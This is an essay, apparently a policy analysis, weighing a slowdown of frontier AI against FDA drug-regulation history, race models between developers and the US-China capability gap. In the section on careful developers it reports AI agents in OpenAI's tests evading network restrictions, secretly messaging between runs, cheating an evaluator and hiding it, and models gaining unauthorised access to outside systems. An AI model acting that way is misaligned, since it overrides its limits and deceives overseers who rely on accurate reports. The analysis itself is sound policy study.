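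Requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* argues that the new requirements would not have stopped thalidomide, and a Cato Institute article (2024) quotes two drug researchers who agree. But other parts of the law addressed what had gone wrong in the United States by giving the FDA control over experimental use and requiring patients' consent.

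### The drug lag

To look for the law's effects, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were less strict. He reported in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. Wardell called the difference a "drug lag".

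A drug lag causes deaths only if the missing drugs are better than the available ones. *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (Wardell, 1974) concluded that Britain had suffered more harm from new drugs but had gained on balance. New drugs caused only a very small share of all drug injuries, and patients who took older drugs instead would have suffered side effects from those. Britain also monitored drugs more rigorously once they were on sale, so monitoring as well as speed may have contributed to its better results. Wardell warned that few methods existed for measuring a drug's benefit to a whole population, so his conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than a count of lives.

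The gap was especially wide for heart and circulatory disease. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* says the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while several appeared in Britain. FDA staff told Seidman about an official who could block cardiovascular drugs alone, distrusted whatever companies said and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, then reorganised and began approving them again. At least part of the lag therefore came from how one person applied the law, and the FDA could fix that without a change in the law.

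At first the FDA denied that Americans were missing anything important. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau, Richard Crout, withdrew that claim and called some lag in important drugs an inevitable result of the legal standards. *The drug lag* (1989) found that the lag continued between 1977 and 1987, when Britain was first with 114 new drugs and the United States with 41. When Britain was first, its average lead was about five years.

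### Peltzman's missing drugs

Wardell counted drugs that existed somewhere, but the economist Sam Peltzman also wanted to include drugs that companies never developed because testing had become too expensive. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) reports that the number of entirely new drugs fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how much of this decline was due to the amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. The model fitted the years before the amendments fairly well. For the years afterwards it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

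Peltzman examined whether the law had helped consumers by keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug would have fallen over its first four years as they discovered the truth. Demand hardly fell, which suggested that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs but cost them $350 million to $450 million through lost drugs, lost information and weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

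Several parts of this argument are open to doubt:

- The forecast rests on only 15 years of data, and it counts anything else that changed around 1962 as an effect of the law. The thalidomide disaster might have made companies more careful even without new rules. Peltzman could answer that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, although the disaster had affected Britain too.
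- A count of new drugs treats a minor variant and a breakthrough alike. The FDA told a Senate committee that the rate of truly important new drugs had stayed stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's list was subjective and that an unpublished version did show a significant change.
- Sales are a poor measure of medical value, because the doctor who chooses a drug doesn't pay for it or take it. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, cited a popular drug that most experts thought doctors should hardly ever use.

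The net loss is also measured in money. Peltzman studied safety separately and, by Seidman's summary, found that the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor delayed any extraordinary advance. Peltzman still thought that a higher risk of disasters would be worth accepting to get major advances sooner, but this part of the work was much more speculative. It is far weaker evidence that the law led to many deaths than one might infer from the famous fall from 41.5 to 16.1.

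Nelson repeatedly asked Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans couldn't get. Peltzman named two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, which suited some patients with asthma who couldn't take the American alternative. In 1975 practolol's manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes, blinding some of them. One harmful drug doesn't refute the case against delay, but it shows why an analyst can't count every withheld drug as a loss to patients.

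### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 reversed part of the slowdown. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines of six months for the most promising drugs and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. Researchers could treat the change as a natural experiment, since the same agency had reviewed drugs at two speeds.

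A group of economists estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the losses, they counted every drug that companies submitted in the first decade of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, attributed all of those withdrawals to the law, and assumed that the drugs had helped nobody. Even with these assumptions, the losses came to about 56,000 years.

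The comparison favours speed but is less decisive than it looks. The economists calculated the gains in money and converted them into years of life, rather than counting patients who survived. Their upper limit on losses also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

The economist Mary Olson studied adverse reactions to 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ. Doctors and patients reported 17,797 deaths from these reactions in the drugs' first two years on the market. When a review was 10 months shorter, reported deaths were 11 percent higher.

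By a rough calculation, the faster pace accounts for about 2,400 of the reported deaths if reviews became 14 months shorter and Olson's relationship is causal. Those patients would have to have lost an average of 58 years of life each to cancel even the economists' low estimate of the gains. But people report only a fraction of adverse reactions. If the true number of deaths was ten times as high, an average loss of about six years would be enough.

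It is also uncertain whether speed caused the harm. The FDA gives priority to novel drugs, which tend to have more unexpected side effects, so novelty rather than faster review might explain the additional reported harm. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski 2008) found no link between review time and serious reactions after accounting for each drug's novelty and how long other countries had used it. It did find more serious reactions to drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch elsewhere. One likely reason is that the earlier drug lag had let American doctors learn from side effects in foreign patients. Faster FDA approval removed some of that protection, which had depended on other countries taking the risk first.

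In a 2008 study, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked at deadlines instead of average speed, comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter corrected them, as KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected version, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received the most serious type of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

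*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2011 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, suggests that deadlines cut short the final discussions in which officials decide on warnings and plans to manage a drug's risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the follow-up with cleaned data and other explanatory factors, and the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides were defending earlier positions. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* supports Carpenter's explanation with evidence from several countries, where approvals surge in December and at the ends of months, and drugs approved then have more adverse effects.

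These findings are compatible because the 1992 law both paid for more reviewers, who could finish sooner without doing less work, and set deadlines that could force them to stop early. Overall, the law may have saved many more years of life than were lost because of it, while the deadlines did some avoidable damage. If so, more reviewers with more flexible deadlines would be a risk-superior option, although no study has tested that combination directly.

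### How much evidence to demand

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Decades later the FDA did approve it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. A danger that was intolerable in a sedative was acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease, with strict controls to prevent use in pregnancy.

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about whether a drug works. Chance alone can make a useless drug look effective in a trial. Regulators therefore set a threshold, conventionally 2.5 percent, for the probability that a useless drug passes. A lower threshold demands stronger evidence, but it also causes more drugs that work to fail. The expected harm is

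u × s × W + (1 − u) × m × D

where u is the share of tested drugs that are useless, s is the threshold, W is the harm from approving a useless drug, m is the chance that a drug that works fails the trial, and D is the harm from rejecting it. Raising s lowers m, so the best threshold depends on how W compares with D.

Suppose half of the tested drugs work, and trials are large enough to detect 80 percent of them at the conventional significance threshold.

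| Harm from approving a useless drug, compared with rejecting one that works | Best threshold | Working drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 1.3% | 72% |
| 5 times as great | 2.4% | 80% |
| Equal | 8% | 92% |
| One-tenth as great | 28% | 99% |

In this example, the conventional threshold is therefore about right if a wrongful approval does five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That ratio might be reasonable for a headache pill, but it is hard to defend for a drug against a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it and has no good treatment.

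*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) presents a more detailed calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States, using national data on the death and disability each causes. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the best threshold was 27.9 percent, about eleven times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2 percent. The FDA's usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Another version of the paper gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent and 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the exact figures depend on the assumptions.

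A lenient threshold also changes which drugs companies test. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a large trial. At a threshold of 2.5 percent, a company that knew its drug was useless could expect to profit from testing it only if approval would bring in more than $8 billion. At 27.9 percent, about $720 million would be enough. The share of useless drugs, u, could then rise and cancel some of the benefit of leniency. The paper suggests loosening the threshold for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less to gain from testing a drug they know is useless.

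The FDA already has some discretion over how much evidence it requires. In 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which can combine a trial's results with outside evidence. Companies that use this flexibility must do more to justify a trial's design in advance, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

### The case for slow approval

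The gap between a drug's launch dates in two countries depends on where companies choose to apply first as well as on how long regulators take, since the FDA can't approve a drug that nobody has submitted. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) reports that many companies launched abroad first in the 1970s and 1980s, and identifies strict US regulation as one contributing cause. The FDA is therefore responsible for only part of the lag, but that part includes some of the delay caused by companies choosing to launch elsewhere first.

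Many delayed drugs also offer little that patients can't already get. If three similar drugs for high blood pressure are on sale, a fourth may help only the few people who can't tolerate the others. The protection lost by delaying it is then much smaller than its total benefit. The average delay is a poor measure of lives lost, because a few important drugs probably account for most of the harm.

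Testing also has benefits. A trial that shows a drug doesn't work keeps doctors from prescribing it in place of one that does. Trials also give doctors information about doses and side effects that they couldn't reliably get from treating a few patients each. Even Peltzman acknowledged that independent certification could make people more willing to buy new drugs, which would encourage companies to develop more of them. The fall in new drugs after 1962 suggests that this effect was smaller than the cost of compliance, at least in the early years. But the strict rules helped build public trust and trial methods over decades, and a comparison of the 1950s with the 1960s can't measure the benefit to later drugs.

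### What carries over to other technologies

Delaying any protective technology can lead to deaths. The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one, but this difference may not apply to frontier AI. No AI catastrophe has left victims like thalidomide's, so officials may not face the pressure towards caution that Schmidt described.

Regulators can also correct mistakes with drugs. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and a company can withdraw it once doctors recognise the pattern, though this takes time. A 2007 US law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs after approval, but *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, an AJMC article, describes a study of 560 drugs that found the law made no overall difference to how soon the first safety action came. Even during such delays, most people are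 not taking the drug. Losing control of a very capable AI system could harm people who had never used it, in every country at once, and might leave nobody able to reverse the mistake.

If a wrongful approval did 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the best threshold in the simple example would be about 1 in 18,000, and a regulator using it would reject 86 percent of good products. With four times as much test data, the regulator could approve 94 percent of them at an even stricter threshold. When the errors are this unequal, better tests help far more than arguing about the threshold. But drug trials can compare thousands of patients with a control group, and nobody can run a similar trial of whether an AI system will cause a global catastrophe.

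An AI model can also do harm before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas an unapproved drug does no harm in a warehouse. A regulator can therefore control most of a drug's risk by deciding when sales may begin.

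## Would less careful developers take the lead?

If an AI company slows down on its own, a less careful competitor may overtake it. A drug company waiting for approval is protected from this because its competitors have to wait too.

People raised this objection as soon as they began to debate a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) feared that a badly designed rule with many loopholes would work as an "honor system" in which the people most worried about AI stopped developing it while the least worried raced ahead. Protective measures would then fall even further behind capabilities.

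Karnofsky was open to some pauses. If everyone had shared Karnofsky's views, there would have been a worldwide pause backed by regulation. Karnofsky thought a US law against training runs above a certain size would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. An executive order that the next president would probably overturn seemed bad. Karnofsky had little confidence in either guess. Karnofsky also disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

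*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause could do harm. One is that work might "shift towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is or weigh it against the benefits of a pause.

The argument depends on four claims:

1. The developers who slow down are more careful than the ones who don't.
2. The others are close enough behind to take the lead.
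3. The others don't slow down in response.
4. The world is in more danger when a less careful developer leads.

### Are the developers who slow down more careful?

One way to compare developers is to read their safety policies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

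| Developer | Overall score | Measures to reduce risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |

The other seven companies scored between 8 and 24 percent. These results give the argument some support, since Anthropic came first and later delayed its own training. But it beat OpenAI by only one point, and its framework earned about a third of the marks. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

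The order also depends on who does the rating. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The AI Lab Watch project considered more than the frameworks, and so gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

Companies may also be more or less careful than their documents suggest. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores are also somewhat dated, since Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

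No Chinese company appears in the ranking because none had published a framework. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised in Seoul to publish one, as had the French company Mistral, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. A company without a framework may still be careful, but outsiders have no commitments to hold it to.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of how a leading company behaves, and the company involved, OpenAI, has the second-best framework. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel found that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed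 the individual steps.

Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had used to run it. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built a new message board.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A company may have reported no such incidents because its controls are better or because it hasn't looked for any.

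A company can also slow down because it has been careless. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI was deliberately slowing development after the attack. When a company slows down because its controls have just failed, the rivals that overtake it may well be more careful. A law that binds every company in a country also applies to careful and careless ones alike. The claim that careful developers are the ones who slow down therefore fits voluntary restraint and easily evaded rules much better than it fits an enforced limit.

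### When would a rival slow down too?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from a stop to top speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed.

Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

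Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk of an all-out race as a disaster rate, λ. Three numbers determine how high λ must be before the firms hold back: α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability; β, the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows; and g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and neither would keep to a safe pace for good.
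- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or hold back. Each races if it expects the other to race regardless, and holds back if it expects the other to do the same.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer stable, because a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The lower limit contains α − β because, when both firms race, each one's progress reduces the other's profit. The upper limit contains only α because a firm whose rival always races loses the full benefit of its own progress when it slows down.

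In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both held back. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. That small loss is enough to keep a profit-seeking firm in the race if it expects no cooperation.

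This helps to explain a disagreement about whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies that they face one. He thinks the situation is so dangerous that it isn't rational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier company, and that if one company stops, it is easier for others to stop.

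If the first of these claims is true, the risk from AI is above the model's upper limit. The second could be true at a lower level of risk, where a company's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree that companies should stop alone, but he was much less sure of his position than two weeks earlier. Nobody has measured the real disaster rate, so the model can't settle the matter.

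Cooperation in the model also lets the follower catch up, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear. The leader holds back while the follower races until the two are level, and then both advance at the same rate as safety progress. Catching up does no harm in the model because Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms are equally careful. A follower that neglected safety would become dangerous at a lower level of capability, perhaps well before it caught up. The model therefore helps in judging whether a rival would slow down, but not whether it matters which firm leads.

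Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose a firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, six months after building it. If the safe pace of development is half the top speed, a firm that secretly races during those six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at top speed. The other firm can start racing once it finds out, but the cheater keeps its lead and earns more until a disaster happens.

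Below the lower limit, cooperation fails however short the delay is, and above the upper limit it can survive any delay. Between the two limits, it can survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress sooner.

### How much can one company achieve alone?

Gan simulates a race between three equally careful companies. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

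Racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The common rule that maximises their combined expected profits allows almost no compute for capability research. Under that rule, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. The best rule that delays them by at most a year would reduce the chance to 47 percent.

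To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much danger an extra month must remove before a company accepts the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025, which is the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. About 0.075 of this comes from competition for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates.

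Gan then makes one company hold back and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained company's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one company holds back | Chance if all three follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A limit that one company adopts alone reduces risk by less than a third as much as the same limit would if it bound everyone. That is still a large reduction, and it contradicts the view of Rosenbacke and colleagues that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest continue.

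Most of the reduction comes from the company's own restraint rather than its rivals' response. By Gan's formulas, near-total restraint by one company would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent even if its rivals had stayed at 50 percent. The rivals' cut to 35 percent delays them by only about two months because they keep adding chips.

For the same reason, a company that halves its capability research finishes only about four months later. In the model, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 27 percent if the others don't respond. But Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader delayed by four months could still lose its lead. At least within the United States, other companies are probably close enough to take over.

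Rivals might also speed up when one company slows down. Their chances of winning rise, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be patient. But if each still has a fairly small chance of winning, another month's head start also becomes worth more, which gives them a reason to hurry. For small amounts of restraint, Gan finds that the reason for patience is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each company would keep without it, where N is the number of companies.

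With two companies the threshold is zero, so the other always slows down. With three companies the prize must be worth more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. The five large US developers might therefore respond to one another's restraint less helpfully than the table suggests. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, The Information estimated that Anthropic alone had signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

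On the other hand, the companies in Gan's model keep their discoveries private. Real followers copy from the leader, so a slowdown by the leader could delay them more than the model predicts, especially if they depend on it for new ideas.

Gan took several of the most important numbers from other people's judgements or chose them as illustrations:

- The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers the chance to 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69.
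- Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half of their compute on capability research, then set the strength of competition to produce this result. The model therefore can't tell us how hard real companies race.
- Gan assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. If it made up a quarter and nothing else changed, racing companies would spend only 8 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.
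- If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of competition makes the companies settle on the assumed 50 percent.

The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The more useful result is that one company's restraint can reduce risk even if its rivals hardly respond, as long as they don't speed up too much.

### Would audits or openness slow the race?

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit. He finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from getting ahead.

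Audits could still make development safer by leading companies to do more safety research. But if all companies raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking compute away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent.

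Better safety research has a similar effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the companies would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Their extra speed would cancel about a quarter of the improvement.

This can be reconciled with Fudenberg and Koh's case for inspectors, because Gan's companies choose a research share once and stick to it, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they learn. Inspection can slow a race if it lets each company see that its rivals are holding back and respond quickly if they stop. An auditor who reports only to the company's own board doesn't reassure competitors, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

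Gan's other way to slow the race is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. The companies would then advance together, so none could get ahead by working faster. Each would also take into account all the danger its research added, because that research would advance every company's AI equally, including its own. In Gan's model, the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

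In practice, openness would fall short of this. A company that published late would keep a head start in the meantime, and it could hold back its best findings. Published work would also reach foreign rivals. Because the companies in Gan's model are equally careful, the model leaves out the danger of giving the leader's discoveries to a reckless competitor.

### How much does it matter who leads?

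Restraint may make the world safer even if rivals are close behind and won't wait. If each company's work adds its own danger, as in Gan's model, a careful company that stops removes its share, even when its rivals are much less careful. Total risk rises only if the rivals then speed up or become more reckless, and this adds more risk than the careful company removed.

The argument is much stronger if the danger depends mainly on which developer wins the race. In that case, as the earlier calculation showed, a slowdown helps only if it increases a developer's safety advantage over its rival by a larger factor than it reduces the developer's chance of winning.

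Suppose the rival would have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and slowing down lowers the careful developer's own chance by five percentage points. If the careful developer started at 25 percent, its safety advantage over the rival grows from 50 points to 55, so slowing down raises total risk if it loses a tenth of its chance of arriving first. If it started at 70 percent, its advantage doubles from 5 points to 10, and it could lose almost half of its chance of arriving first and still reduce total risk.

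The main disagreement is over how much safer the most careful company is than the others. If it is far safer, there is good reason to protect its lead, but if the companies are all about equally dangerous, making each of them safer matters much more. The evidence on this is thin. Framework scores of 34 and 16 percent don't measure how much less likely the higher-scoring company is to lose control of its models.

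The limited evidence suggests that the gap between more and less careful developers is modest. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped at every company they assessed. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, has said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. A careful company may still be much better than its rivals at preventing misuse. Companies are easier to compare on misuse because criminals already attack the models on sale.

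A lead could also become more valuable later. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after a company builds a system capable of superhuman work, because researchers can then study the system itself. A careful leader could use that period only if no rival were about to launch a similar system. A careful company might also influence others while it leads. After Amodei offered outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, for example, Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These are reasons for a careful company to save some of its lead for a more dangerous stage, but doing so helps only if the company slows down then.

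Companies can also use the argument to excuse almost anything. Every developer except the least careful can truthfully say that a less careful one would take its place, so they can all keep racing even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied measure a model's risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

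The same reasoning can encourage careful people to start new companies. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* notes that people who were worried about AI founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The campaign group calls it lucky that the biggest companies have safety in their culture. But each new competitor puts pressure on the rest. In Gan's model, companies devote 11 percent of their compute to capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. Gan adjusts for the number of companies, so this increase comes only from their speed. A careful newcomer therefore lowers the risk only if its safety outweighs the extra racing it causes.

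PauseAI accepts that a fixed-length pause could let less safety-minded companies catch up. It therefore proposes a pause that ends only when developers can prove they can build AI safely. This would stop those companies from using the time to prepare for a race afterwards, but only if governments could enforce the pause for as long as the proof took, possibly decades.

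## Would development move to other countries?

A US law could slow every American developer, careful or careless, but Chinese companies could carry on. Opponents of a slowdown often warn that AI development would "move to China", which could mean three things. American companies or researchers might relocate. Chinese companies might catch up while the Americans wait. Or customers might switch to Chinese models, giving Chinese companies more money to train the next ones.

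Claims about relocation, catching up and customer switching need different evidence. To show relocation, an analyst has to find researchers, data centres or training runs that moved abroad because of the rule. Whether foreign developers catch up depends on how far behind they are and how fast they would advance if the leader slowed down. Customers switching to foreign models matters for safety if those models have weaker safeguards or if the extra revenue speeds up foreign research.

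### Have research restrictions driven work abroad?

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells*, by the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012), estimated the effect from papers that cited the field's founding discoveries, using another young field of biology for comparison. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners then led a recovery.

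A few scientists did leave, including Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell researcher in San Francisco who moved to Cambridge, England, in 2001. But the rule didn't restrict private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. Furman and colleagues measured how much research the United States lost, not how much reappeared elsewhere, so their study doesn't give a leakage rate. It does suggest that scientists can get around a restriction through foreign collaborators without moving.

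A later US restriction is weaker evidence, because it affected too few projects to show much about whether research moves abroad. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It stopped 21 projects at first, exempted 10 of them, and lifted the pause in December 2017 after writing new review rules.

Frontier AI development is harder to move than a biology laboratory because it needs far more equipment. But engineers can remotely train a model on computers in another country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times finding that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on American chips that they couldn't legally buy for use in China. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The Latest in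 U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that the White House says the Beijing company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand.

These are the clearest cases of AI development moving abroad because of a rule, but the rule was an export control and the companies remained Chinese. US law restricted the sale of chips but didn't cover remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. A slowdown law would have the same gap if it applied only to data centres in the United States. If it bound American companies wherever they trained their models, they would have to move their headquarters abroad to escape it, and they would then need chips whose export the US government controls.

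The evidence on whether safety rules would push development abroad consists mostly of predictions rather than records of developers moving. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would push innovation offshore. Several of them would lose business under such restrictions. Users, however, have evaded AI rules. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians made more use of tools for bypassing blocks when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023.

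### How far behind are Chinese developers?

A rival country can catch up even if no developers move there. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose numbers Gan used, estimated the American lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on hacking tasks, and gives its estimates in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

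| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | US and China, general capabilities | 4–8 |
| McGuire | US and China, general capabilities | 6–8 |
| Epoch AI | US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Closed and open-weight models, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |

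The estimates agree fairly well, but the choice of test makes a big difference. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The Chinese news site ifeng reported that the computer scientist Ion Stoica thought Chinese models might now be only two or three months behind. But a week after the release, the American and British governments published a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber capabilities. K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). McGuire puts K3 about six months behind on hacking.

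Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three of AISI's new simulated networks. It still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. This is only partly reassuring, because the hacking ability that anyone can download keeps rising even when the gap stays the same.

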